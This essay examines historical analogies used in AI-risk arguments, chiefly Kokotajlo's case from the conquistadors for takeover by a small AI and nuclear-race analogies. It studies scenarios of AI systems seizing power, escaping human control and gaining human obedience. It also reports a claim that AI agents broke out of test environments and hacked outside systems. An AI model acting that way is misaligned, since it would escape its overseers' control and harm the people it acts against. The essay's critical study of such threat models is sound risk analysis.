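# Historical Catastrophes as Evidence about AI Risk and Powerful Actors

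## How an argument from a past catastrophe works

People who study the risks of advanced AI often reason from historical catastrophes, such as conquests by small armies, the building of the atomic bomb, and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They use these events to judge what powerful people might do with AI and what AI systems might do on their own. They rely on history partly because no AI system has taken over a country, so past events of comparable size are the closest evidence they have.

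By late 2026 such arguments had spread well beyond specialists. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. In a column that Caixin published in Chinese that October, "No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'" (title translated), the historian Adam Tooze noted that the White House had tied its Genesis Mission for AI to the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Garton Ash (2026) wrote in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that one reason for the urgency was that, within a few months, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their test environments and hacked into outside systems.

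### The parts of the argument

One of the clearest examples is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written in 2020 for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and a little over two years later the Aztec empire of several million people had fallen. The Spaniards had better weapons, though in Kokotajlo's view not vastly better. He concluded that a small force with very few resources can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and that takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.

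This argument starts from a past event, called the source case, which here is the conquest of Mexico. It uses that event to understand a present or future situation, called the target case, which here is an attempt by a small AI, or by a small group equipped with AI, to seize power. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of such arguments: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and both excellent and worthless arguments can have this form.

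Counting resemblances does not separate good analogies from bad ones, because any two things resemble each other in countless ways, most of which have no bearing on the conclusion. Bartha repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent lines do too.

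Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, named the missing ingredient in 1966. She laid an analogy out as a table with one column for each case. For Kokotajlo's argument it would look roughly like this:

| | Source case: Mexico, 1519–1521 | Target case: a small AI, or a small group with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resources at the start | A few hundred soldiers | Little territory, money or hardware |
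| Technology | Better than the defenders', not overwhelmingly so | Better software, perhaps no new physical weapons |
| Strategy and diplomacy | Experience of conquest, skill at winning local allies | Skill at planning and persuasion |
| Opponents | Rival cities | Rival states and companies |
| Outcome | Conquest of an empire | Conquest of a large region (inferred) |

Hesse called the similarities across each row horizontal relations, and the causal connections down each column, within a single case, vertical relations. The argument depends on both. The conditions in the upper rows of the Mexican column must have produced the conquest at the bottom, and the same conditions must hold, or plausibly could hold, in the AI case. If the Spaniards won for a reason that the table leaves out, the similarities in it don't support the argument.

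Bartha thinks that Hesse's demand for a causal connection is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning too would be attracted by metal points. He knew of a strong correlation between the twelve properties and this attraction, but of no cause linking them, and his guess was still a good one. But Franklin could call for an experiment to test it. Someone arguing from the fall of an empire cannot run an experiment and usually has only a handful of cases, so in practice the argument depends on the causal account.

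Under the theory Bartha proposes in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), the arguer must state a clear relationship in the source case and show that it could generalise. In a review of the book, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran explains that some features of the source case are critical, because the relationship depends on them, and the rest are secondary. An analogy makes its conclusion plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and no critical feature is known to be missing from the target case.

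This standard is easy to meet, but an argument that meets it supports only a modest conclusion. Easwaran compares the reasoner to someone shopping for a used car with incomplete information. If one car is worth considering, then a second car that shares some of its relevant features, and has no known relevant difference, is worth considering too. The buyer has a reason to look at the second car, but not yet a reason to buy it. Similarly, a sound analogy with Cortés would show that AI takeover deserves investigation, but not how probable it is.

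### Which differences matter

Critics of historical analogies tend to answer them with a list of differences, but the length of the list means very little. Easwaran's best illustration is the old argument for life on Mars, which the philosopher Thomas Reid based on the planet's similarities to Earth, such as orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and having moons. Life on Earth needs liquid water and an atmosphere, so the analogy became much weaker when Mars turned out to lack them. It recovered somewhat when researchers found that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold stopped counting against it once biologists found organisms in Antarctic ice. Even a seemingly trivial difference, the small size of the Martian moons, may be decisive if life began in tide pools, because those moons could never have raised a tide.

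The test rules out many of the objections a critic might first raise to the Mexico case. Cortés lived in another century, practised a religion and wanted gold, but none of these facts affects Kokotajlo's explanation of why he won. An AI system's lack of a body seems a more serious difference, but it matters only if the AI could not get people or machines to act for it, because on Kokotajlo's account the Spaniards succeeded largely through diplomacy, and local allies did much of the fighting.

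Smallpox is a harder case. If the epidemic broke the Aztec state and the soldiers merely took advantage, then the cause of the conquest has no obvious counterpart in the AI case, and the analogy fails. Kokotajlo replied to this objection that disease helped mainly by spreading chaos, which the Spaniards could exploit. That reply preserves the analogy but narrows its conclusion to what small groups can do in times of general disruption.

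Kokotajlo raises a difference that may be even more damaging. He thinks the conquistadors were more cunning because they, or people they had learned from, had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had not. No AI system would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that superior intelligence might confer the same benefits. It might, but the conquest of Mexico offers no evidence either way, since he does not claim that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. He adds that his conclusion becomes even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience. This holds only if nothing else filled the gap, because whatever else explained their victory would need its own counterpart on the AI side.

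Whether a difference is critical also depends on the conclusion being argued for. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that political economy separates today's AI race from the Manhattan Project, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb programme would not have set off a stock market crash. This difference is a strong objection to the claim that governments will manage AI as they managed the nuclear arms race, because it directly affects how freely a government can act. It doesn't weaken the claim that people will go on building a technology they fear, since it gives the builders another motive to continue.

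Some alleged differences rest on mistakes about the source case. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, points out that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay. Governments and experts drew that line through negotiation, yet people often say that nuclear technology had a hard line and AI has none. Such errors survive because advocates pick out similarities and critics pick out differences, and, as Bartha notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither list is anything like a random sample of the facts.

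### Four claims that one catastrophe can support

Even a sound analogy doesn't settle what the past event is evidence for. Writers on AI draw at least four kinds of conclusion from history: that something is possible, that a kind of decision recurs, that something happens often, and that one person's actions changed the outcome. Each needs its own evidence, and many of the problems in this literature arise when a writer proves one conclusion but asserts another.

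An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because it has happened at least once. It needs only one well-documented case, and further cases add little. It works best against a sweeping denial, as when Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire is used to refute the claim that a force of a few hundred can never bring down an empire. For AI the proof is incomplete, because history shows only that a few hundred humans could do it, and applying this to an AI system still depends on the analogy. Even so, possibility is the easiest of the four conclusions to defend, because a weak conclusion doesn't need as close an analogy as a strong one.

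A claim that people will repeat a past decision is about their reasons for making it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people at AI companies keep building systems that they think might destroy civilisation. He looks for the answer in the reasons that led physicists to build the atomic bomb, including the fear that an enemy would build it first. He finds that some of the same reasons apply today and concludes that superintelligent AI will very probably be built if it is feasible. Such a claim needs records of why the earlier people acted as they did, evidence that people now act for the same reasons, and a search for people who had those reasons but did not act on them.

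Aristotle illustrated this kind of argument with a war. The Thebans suffered for fighting their neighbours the Phocians, so fighting neighbours is an evil, so the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans. The argument infers a general rule from one case and applies it to another, so it depends on the rule. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright allows that a single careful experiment can sometimes justify a rule, provided that the experimenter controls the materials and knows the background conditions. Historians of a wartime weapons programme are never in that position, and others draw a contrary rule from the same events. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and agency, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bomb was bound to come. The project alone cannot show which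 reading is right.

To say that an outcome is frequent, one needs a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including those where nothing happened. Suppose three small expeditions each conquered an empire. If four such expeditions set out, the base rate is 75%. If three hundred set out, it is 1%. In both cases the conquests are an existence proof that a small expedition can conquer an empire, but a base rate of 75% is reason to worry far more than a base rate of 1%.

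Kokotajlo's claim that conquest by a small force is "occasionally possible" is already partly a claim about frequency, and he tries to answer the charge that he picked his cases. He argues that three conquerors from one small region took on three separate opponents within a few decades, and he thinks there were few failures to set against them. He also reports that he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro, the conqueror of Peru, that a similar story must exist, and only then learned of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The successful prediction is some evidence for his claim, but he was looking for another success. Counting every comparable expedition, including those that ended in shipwreck or massacre, would have been a much harder test.

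The last kind of claim is that a catastrophe would not have happened without one particular person. Proof that a ruler gave the orders is not enough to establish this, because someone else might have given similar ones. It also takes evidence about who else could have taken power, what they wanted, and what pressures they would have faced. Kokotajlo doubts that the conquistadors won simply because they were all exceptional commanders, since that would place too much innate talent in one small region at one time. He looks instead for causes that they shared. The better those causes explain the conquistadors' victories in general, the less reason there is to think that the fall of Mexico depended on Cortés in particular.

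Some writers use history without drawing any of these conclusions about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect, and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that the nuclear record can still supply concepts, warnings about policies that failed, and a wider sense of what governments might consider. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed, but it shows that great powers once seriously discussed the idea. Hatz thinks it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not support a forecast.

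### People who control AI, and AI systems themselves

In this literature, a powerful actor is a person, small group, state or AI system that can impose large consequences on others. The term causes confusion because it covers both AI systems and the people who control them. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) is worried about people when he faults the leaders of AI companies for duplicity and egomania, and the American and Chinese presidents for failings of their own. Garton Ash's description of agents breaking out of their test environments expresses a worry about the systems themselves.

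An argument can shift from the risk of people using AI to seize power to the risk of AI seizing power itself. For example, it might start from the premises that small groups have seized control of states and that advanced AI will make small groups more capable, then conclude that AI may seize control of a state. These premises are about people with better tools, so they support a warning about an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group or one person relies on advanced AI to seize power. The conclusion is instead about AI acting in the group's place.

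*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende, as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The paper concedes that humans carried out the entire coup, but calls it conceivable that an autonomous AI with harmful goals could orchestrate something similar from a distance. That may be conceivable, but the coup has no bearing on whether it could happen. Chile's generals had soldiers who obeyed them, and any argument for an AI takeover has to include an account of how an AI system would acquire that obedience. Kokotajlo passes over the same gap in a single sentence, in which he imagines a faction of humans with AI advisers defeating the humans without them, after which the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers.

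When the argument is about people who control AI, much of the causal account still applies, because the actors are human and have familiar ambitions and fears. The open question is how much AI would add to what they can do. Someone arguing about AI systems themselves must also show that a system would have aims that conflict with those of the people around it, that it could pursue them without being stopped, and that people or machines would carry out its instructions. Evidence for these claims has to come from the study of AI systems, because sixteenth-century conquests and military coups cannot provide it.

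Reducing one of the two dangers can even increase the other. An AI system that always obeys its owner is unlikely to seize power for itself, but it would be ideal for a general planning a coup.

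## Precedents for a small group taking power: the Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The argument from the conquistadors began as a reply to a common view of what an AI takeover would require. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave in June 2020, describes that view most clearly. On this view, a new AI would start in a laboratory with very little money and no army. To take over the world, it would need more strength than everyone else combined, which it could get only from godlike intelligence or irresistible weapons. Anyone who doubts that an AI will ever have so large an advantage can then dismiss the idea of takeover.

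Kokotajlo offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century, of which Cortés's invasion of Mexico is the best known. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, which was larger than the Aztec one, with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor Atahualpa with a promise of peace, captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of its trade. The main facts, as Kokotajlo gives them, are these:

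| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at the landing | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some of the Inca generals | Allies won by exploiting local conflicts |
| Disorder among opponents | Resentful subject cities, then smallpox | Civil war and plague | Local conflicts, but no plague or civil war |
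| Result | Aztec capital falls, 1521 | Spanish dominance complete, 1572 | Strategic ports, by 1513 |

He thinks a force can make such conquests, and can make them quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, very little information about the place it is invading, and quarrels in its own ranks. A single conqueror with these weaknesses would refute the view he was answering, so it matters whether the conquistadors really had them.

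### Few soldiers and many allies

Cortés landed with roughly a thousandth of the troops that Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, could field. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors, facing an Aztec army of between 80,000 and 300,000. His Indigenous fighters outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to one, and the two armies may have been about the same size.

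Historians now treat these allies as central to the conquests. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books on the subject, including a new edition of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Dyck thinks scholars spent most of five centuries on the misleading question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Restall now regrets his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards. Stefan Rinke, whose book is also reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spaniards because they found them useful.

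Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies' role, and in the talk he builds a general account of conquest on diplomacy. He argues that military takeover is a process of persuading people to obey you. The conqueror wins some battles and becomes a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Every victory brings in new allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

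If this is right, the Tlaxcalan army is evidence that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everybody else. But the conquest of Mexico then shows only that a few hundred outsiders could end up on top after joining a war that many local people already wanted to fight. It doesn't show that they could have overpowered a society of millions on their own, or what they could have done against a people without serious enemies nearby.

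The Spaniards also had the backing of a state. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as cases of non-state groups defeating states, because Spain and Portugal sent only limited reinforcements. But he admits that Cortés and Pizarro may have obtained their first audiences only because they claimed to speak for a great power. The description fits Albuquerque least well, since he had helped the Portuguese king devise the plan and received more support from home than the other two. An AI that escaped its developers would have no state to speak for. If a government had put an AI in charge of its armed forces, the AI might not need one, but it would already have considerable resources.

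### Technology, cunning and information

Kokotajlo had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote the original post. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he then wrote down what he expected to find in a long history of the conquests, with a probability for most of his guesses, and graded them after reading the book.

The results support his claim that the technological lead was modest. He found that horses mattered most in Mexico, followed by steel armour and weapons, while hand-held guns mattered little. He had not foreseen how much ships would matter. A shipbuilder in Cortés's company organised the building of a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Kokotajlo wondered whether the Spaniards could have won without it. In the talk he added that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The historian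 R. Alan Covey, whose book on the Incas Dyck also reviews, describes Inca forces capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder, so the defenders were starting to close the technological gap.

Kokotajlo found less support for cunning, which he had proposed as the missing factor because he doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He had put a 65% probability on finding that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but after finishing the book he marked the answer "unclear". The Aztecs had made mistakes, but he could not tell how unreasonable they had been at the time. He was also surprised by how good the Aztecs' intelligence about Cortés had been from the moment Cortés arrived.

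He could confirm that the Spaniards had an advantage in experience. The Aztecs did not know how to fight cavalry, and they learned about cannon and night attacks by losing battles. The Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico, whereas Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out. This weakens the third item on Kokotajlo's list. Although the Spaniards knew little about the lands they invaded, they had a good deal of knowledge about invading, and interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated for Cortés, supplied much of the local knowledge they lacked. The point matters less for AI than it did in 2020, when Kokotajlo imagined a system that had inferred only a few general facts about its creators. Current language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they would not have to overcome ignorance of the world.

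His test had one serious defect, its reliance on a book by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century American. Prescott's work represents the tradition that Dyck's title proposes to exorcise, in which brave and resourceful European men drive the action and Indigenous people have secondary roles. A reader of the predictions objected to the choice and recommended Restall. Kokotajlo agreed that he should read the modern books, but said they looked more tendentious than Prescott's, since Prescott was mainly trying to recount events. Prescott's bias probably makes the result on cunning more telling, because a historian who admired the conquistadors should have provided plenty of evidence that they outwitted their opponents.

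### Quarrels on both sides

Kokotajlo finds the conquistadors' infighting astonishing. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his landed in Mexico to arrest him. He defeated it and took the survivors into his army. Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors before the conquest of Peru was complete. Albuquerque fought Portuguese traitors, took the port of Malacca against a rival's orders and lost his position to intrigue at home.

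No local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and came out on top. Kokotajlo attributes this partly to cunning but "mostly other things", which he does not identify. Some local leaders did try. The Tlaxcalans used Spaniards against the Aztecs, and Andean soldiers fought alongside several of the Spanish factions. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel people allied with the invaders and later rose against them.

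The Spaniards may have won despite their quarrels partly because their opponents were even more divided and did not unite against them. Pizarro reached Atahualpa just after the emperor had defeated his brother in a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that several AI systems could take over while competing with one another, but the conquests support this only if the people resisting the AIs are also divided, as they may well be today.

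### The disease objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, and other readers raised the main objection to the post. Barnett argued that the American empires fell chiefly because Old World diseases devastated populations with no immunity to them, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also gave a rough calculation. If a small force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after an epidemic has cut the region's strength by 90%, the force has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times as strong as itself. That is enough to refute the view that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else.

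The calculation assumes that a society's power falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thought that a society which had lost nine tenths of its people would hardly be a civilisation any longer. If an epidemic kills commanders and officials faster than anyone can replace them, the survivors may be unable to act together at all, and their numbers are then a poor measure of their strength. Albuquerque's case is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Barnett pointed out, he had no help from disease and took only ports, while the two conquerors who had it took empires. Three cases are too few to show whether disease or something else made the difference.

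Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

Kokotajlo judged that without smallpox Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. He gives some of his reasons in his marked predictions. Smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, killing several prominent Tlaxcalans. An Aztec leader who died of it seems to have had an equally able successor. Most importantly, Cortés had already ruled through the captive emperor Moctezuma for several months before the disease arrived, and the revolt that drove him out followed a massacre by his own men.

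That estimate is reasonable, and it has some support from the modern historians in Dyck's review, who also decline to explain the conquests mainly by disease. But it is not an existence proof, because no small European force conquered the Aztec Empire without an epidemic. The great advantage of an existence proof is that nobody can deny the event happened, and Kokotajlo loses that advantage once he has to argue about how likely the conquest would have been without smallpox.

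Deleting the caveat is harder to justify for Peru. Kokotajlo concluded that disease helped Pizarro by reducing the number of Inca troops and setting off the civil war, and that Pizarro would have done as well against a naturally smaller population that was also fighting a civil war. His explanation therefore still depends on the chaos, even if it doesn't require the plague. A narrower caveat would have been better, such as that small forces have overthrown great powers where many people were already willing to fight those powers. He correctly argued in the discussion that such conditions are fairly common, so this caveat would have weakened his argument only slightly.

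### How long the conquests took

Kokotajlo claims that the conquests were quick. Tenochtitlan did fall quickly, but Restall counts the idea that the conquest was complete among his seven myths, and argues that it remained unfinished throughout the sixteenth century. In Peru, even on Kokotajlo's dates, 40 years separated Pizarro's arrival from full Spanish dominance. During that time Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, raised an army and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital. Dyck notes that a second Kaqchikel uprising in Guatemala lasted from 1533 to 1535.

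When a reader kept pressing this point, Kokotajlo gave what is probably his best reply. He said the window of opportunity for resistance is what matters to the victims. Once they no longer have a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, they have been conquered, even if the invaders need another century to bring every village under control. This is also the right way to think about losing control of AI. If people could no longer switch off or overrule a set of AI systems, it would be little comfort that most of daily life continued as before.

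The reply fits central Mexico fairly well, since the Aztecs never recovered their capital. It fits Peru less well, because Manco Inca's rebellion suggests that the conquest could still have been reversed several years after Atahualpa's capture. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese never controlled most of the great states. The same reader described the Portuguese there as one minor power among many, with a few ports and little influence on China or Japan.

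### Looking for the failures

Kokotajlo argues in the post that other conquistadors had little left to try and fail at, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no second Indian Ocean. When asked about failed conquistadors at the talk four months later, he said that probably six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and that the same had very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

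The best-known of these failures was the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred people. Only four of those who marched inland with him got back to Spanish territory, eight years later. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534. His column suffered badly in the Andean snow, and by the time he got across, a rival Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but never found an empire to conquer, and they lost the colony in 1556.

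Albuquerque failed as well when he attacked Aden, a fortified port near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and had to withdraw. Aden was one of the strategic ports he planned to take in order to shut out other traders, and merchants could still reach the Red Sea without Portuguese permission. His plan was therefore incomplete in 1513, although Kokotajlo says he had completed it by then.

These failures don't weaken the existence proof, but they matter for the claim that such conquests happen "occasionally". If there were two great successes in the Americas and between six and twelve failures, then between one in seven and one in four expeditions succeeded. These figures are very rough, since Kokotajlo was guessing from memory and also believes that dozens of lesser conquerors did well. Still, they show how much the success rate depends on cases that his post leaves out.

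It depends even more on which attempts are comparable. Narváez found no empire in Florida, so his fate is little evidence of how empires fare against small invading forces. An AI would operate inside a society from the beginning and would not have to search for one to take over. The relevant attempts are therefore probably those in which a force reached a powerful state and tried to seize it, and this favours Kokotajlo. That count excludes Florida and Venezuela but includes Aden, the wars against the Maya, and any failed invasions of India, of which Kokotajlo thought there had probably been some. According to the reader who questioned him about control, the Maya were harder to conquer than the Aztecs or the Incas because they were politically fragmented.

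The Maya wars suggest a limit to the whole precedent. Pizarro could paralyse the Inca state by capturing its emperor because so much authority depended on him, but the world has nearly two hundred states and no single ruler. Kokotajlo extrapolates from the conquest of large regions to an AI that "takes over the world", although nobody in his three cases conquered more than a region.

The three successes were also connected. Pizarro took advice from Cortés and copied his method of seizing the emperor, and all three conquerors drew on decades of Iberian practice in overseas conquest. Kokotajlo rightly regards this clustering as proof that the victories were no coincidence. But if one success made the next more likely, the three are weaker evidence about small forces in general than three unconnected successes would be. They may show mainly that the Spanish and Portuguese had found a method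 that worked against opponents who had never seen it.

### A longer list of precedents

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a far larger collection. He divided the danger from superintelligent AI into thirteen risks and gave historical precedents for each. He hoped to show people who dismiss such fears as fantasy that the underlying patterns are familiar. His precedents for takeover by a stronger party include Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, as well as the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, the Manchu conquest of China and the spread of rabbits in Australia. A section on hired soldiers who turn against their employers includes Rome's Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned off the imperial throne, and the Mamluks, slave soldiers who took over Egypt. Another section covers machines that act too fast for their supervisors. In 2012, while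 its staff were monitoring the screens, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software deployment.

A list like this adds to a single case because similar outcomes in very different societies make the peculiarities of any one society a less plausible explanation. Smallpox or Moctezuma's indecision might explain why Cortés won, but neither can explain the Mamluk case. The variety also helps people who design safeguards by showing them several ways a ruler can lose control.

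The number of entries adds much less. Miller says he wrote the catalogue with extensive help from AI, and a current language model can find dozens of historical parallels for almost any claim in a few minutes. His broad categories make the search easier. The takeover section, for example, also includes Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023. Repetition can also spread errors. Miller mentions Cortés's alliances with discontented subject peoples, yet credits the conquest to a "tiny coalition", when the coalition at Tenochtitlan had at least 80,000 members.

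The list also cannot show how often any of these things happen. Miller chose his examples because they ended badly, which is called selection on the outcome, so he has nothing to compare them with. His section on mercenaries shows only that powerful guards sometimes turn on their employers. To find out how dangerous it is to hire them, one would also have to count the rulers who hired them and came to no harm. The popes, for example, have employed Swiss guards since 1506 and have never lost power to them. One could take every foreign guard that a European court employed in a given century and count how many turned on their employers. If most did, Miller's section would be a serious warning about how often this happens.

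Several of Miller's own examples ended in defeat for the side that was seizing power. Carthage eventually crushed its rebellious mercenaries. In 1826 an Ottoman sultan destroyed the Janissaries, the slave infantry that had dictated policy to his predecessors. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, marched toward Moscow in 2023 but called off the march within about a day. Miller rightly uses these episodes to show how dangerous hired power can be, but they are also evidence about how employers regain control, and he makes little use of that evidence.

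Miller's argument about takeover also assumes a larger advantage than Kokotajlo's does. Kokotajlo says that an AI might need only a modest advantage, while Miller says that a superintelligence would have a far larger one than Cortés had. Miller argues that if a small advantage was enough in Mexico, a large one should be more than enough now. This follows only if the two advantages are of the same kind. Cortés had horses, steel, ships, experience of earlier conquests, and the support of neighbours of the Aztecs who welcomed him. Miller's superintelligence would be better at planning and foresight, but Kokotajlo, after reading Prescott, marked it "unclear" whether the Spaniards were better at those than the Aztecs.

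## Precedents for building something feared: the atomic bomb

The conquistadors' victories are evidence of what a small force can do once it has an advantage, but not of why people would give an AI system such an advantage while fearing what it might do. To explain that, writers usually cite the Manhattan Project, whose physicists built a weapon many of them thought could destroy civilisation.

Tallarita searches Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons people built a weapon they feared. Besides fear of an enemy bomb, he finds that people believed nobody could hold back a discovery and that states wanted the bomb as a mark of national power. Even people who understood the danger found it hard to believe in. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita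 similarly admits that he has worried about superintelligent AI since 2015 but that the worry has not changed how he lives.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a fuller account of the decisions in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He treats the project as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, but warns that nothing will unfold in quite the same way again. Ord also shows that building the bomb took a series of decisions rather than a single one. Different people made them over six years, and not all of their reasons apply to AI.

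### Fear of a German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. After news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the same idea within about a week. Szilard urged them not to publish. Fermi gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. By the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. That August Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt.

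The Allies built the atomic bomb because they believed they had a rival in Germany. Ord thinks the belief was reasonable, since Germany had started early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But the German physicists never made the case for a huge programme, and Germany decided in 1942 not to try to build a bomb during the war. The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German programme, so they kept racing after Germany had dropped out. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

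Not knowing what Germany was doing also led the Americans to start a second dangerous project. In 1943 some leading physicists feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies, so they began theoretical work on the same kind of weapon. They dropped it when further analysis suggested the Germans were unlikely to try.

AI developers have less need to guess whether they have rivals, because their competitors sell products to the public. They may still misjudge what those competitors have not released. Some people certainly believe that AI is a race. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

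The argument that having a rival justifies building the feared technology yourself applies less easily to AI than to the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that no shelter could withstand an atomic bomb and that the best reply to a German one was the threat of a British one. A British bomb would therefore have given Britain some protection. If the danger of superintelligent AI is that its makers lose control of it, building a second one offers no such protection and may double the risk.

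Kluth compares the AI race to two games that Cold War strategists studied. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so each has a reason to race. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does better by swerving. If a crash means extinction, a determined rival is a reason to hold back. "China will build it anyway" justifies racing only for someone who fears losing the race more than crashing, or who expects to build the technology more safely than the rival would.

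AI companies have relied heavily on the hope of building AI more safely than others would. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a history of Google DeepMind, recalls that two of its founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Worry about rivals has thus helped to produce several new competitors. Szilard also wanted the bomb in safer hands, but he did not claim that American engineers would build one less likely to get out of control.

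### "Someone else will do it"

The letter to Roosevelt had less effect than its fame suggests. It led to a badly run committee, and over the next three years the government spent only $15 million. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb could be built, but the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and helped persuade American physicists to push for a larger effort. In the following three years the United States spent over a hundred times as much as it had in the first three. At its peak the project employed nearly one in every thousand people in the country.

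James Chadwick, who had won the Nobel Prize for discovering the neutron, concluded in the spring of 1941 that some country would inevitably build an atomic bomb. He started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Tallarita notes that if the bomb was inevitable, it was pointless to ask whether anyone should build it.

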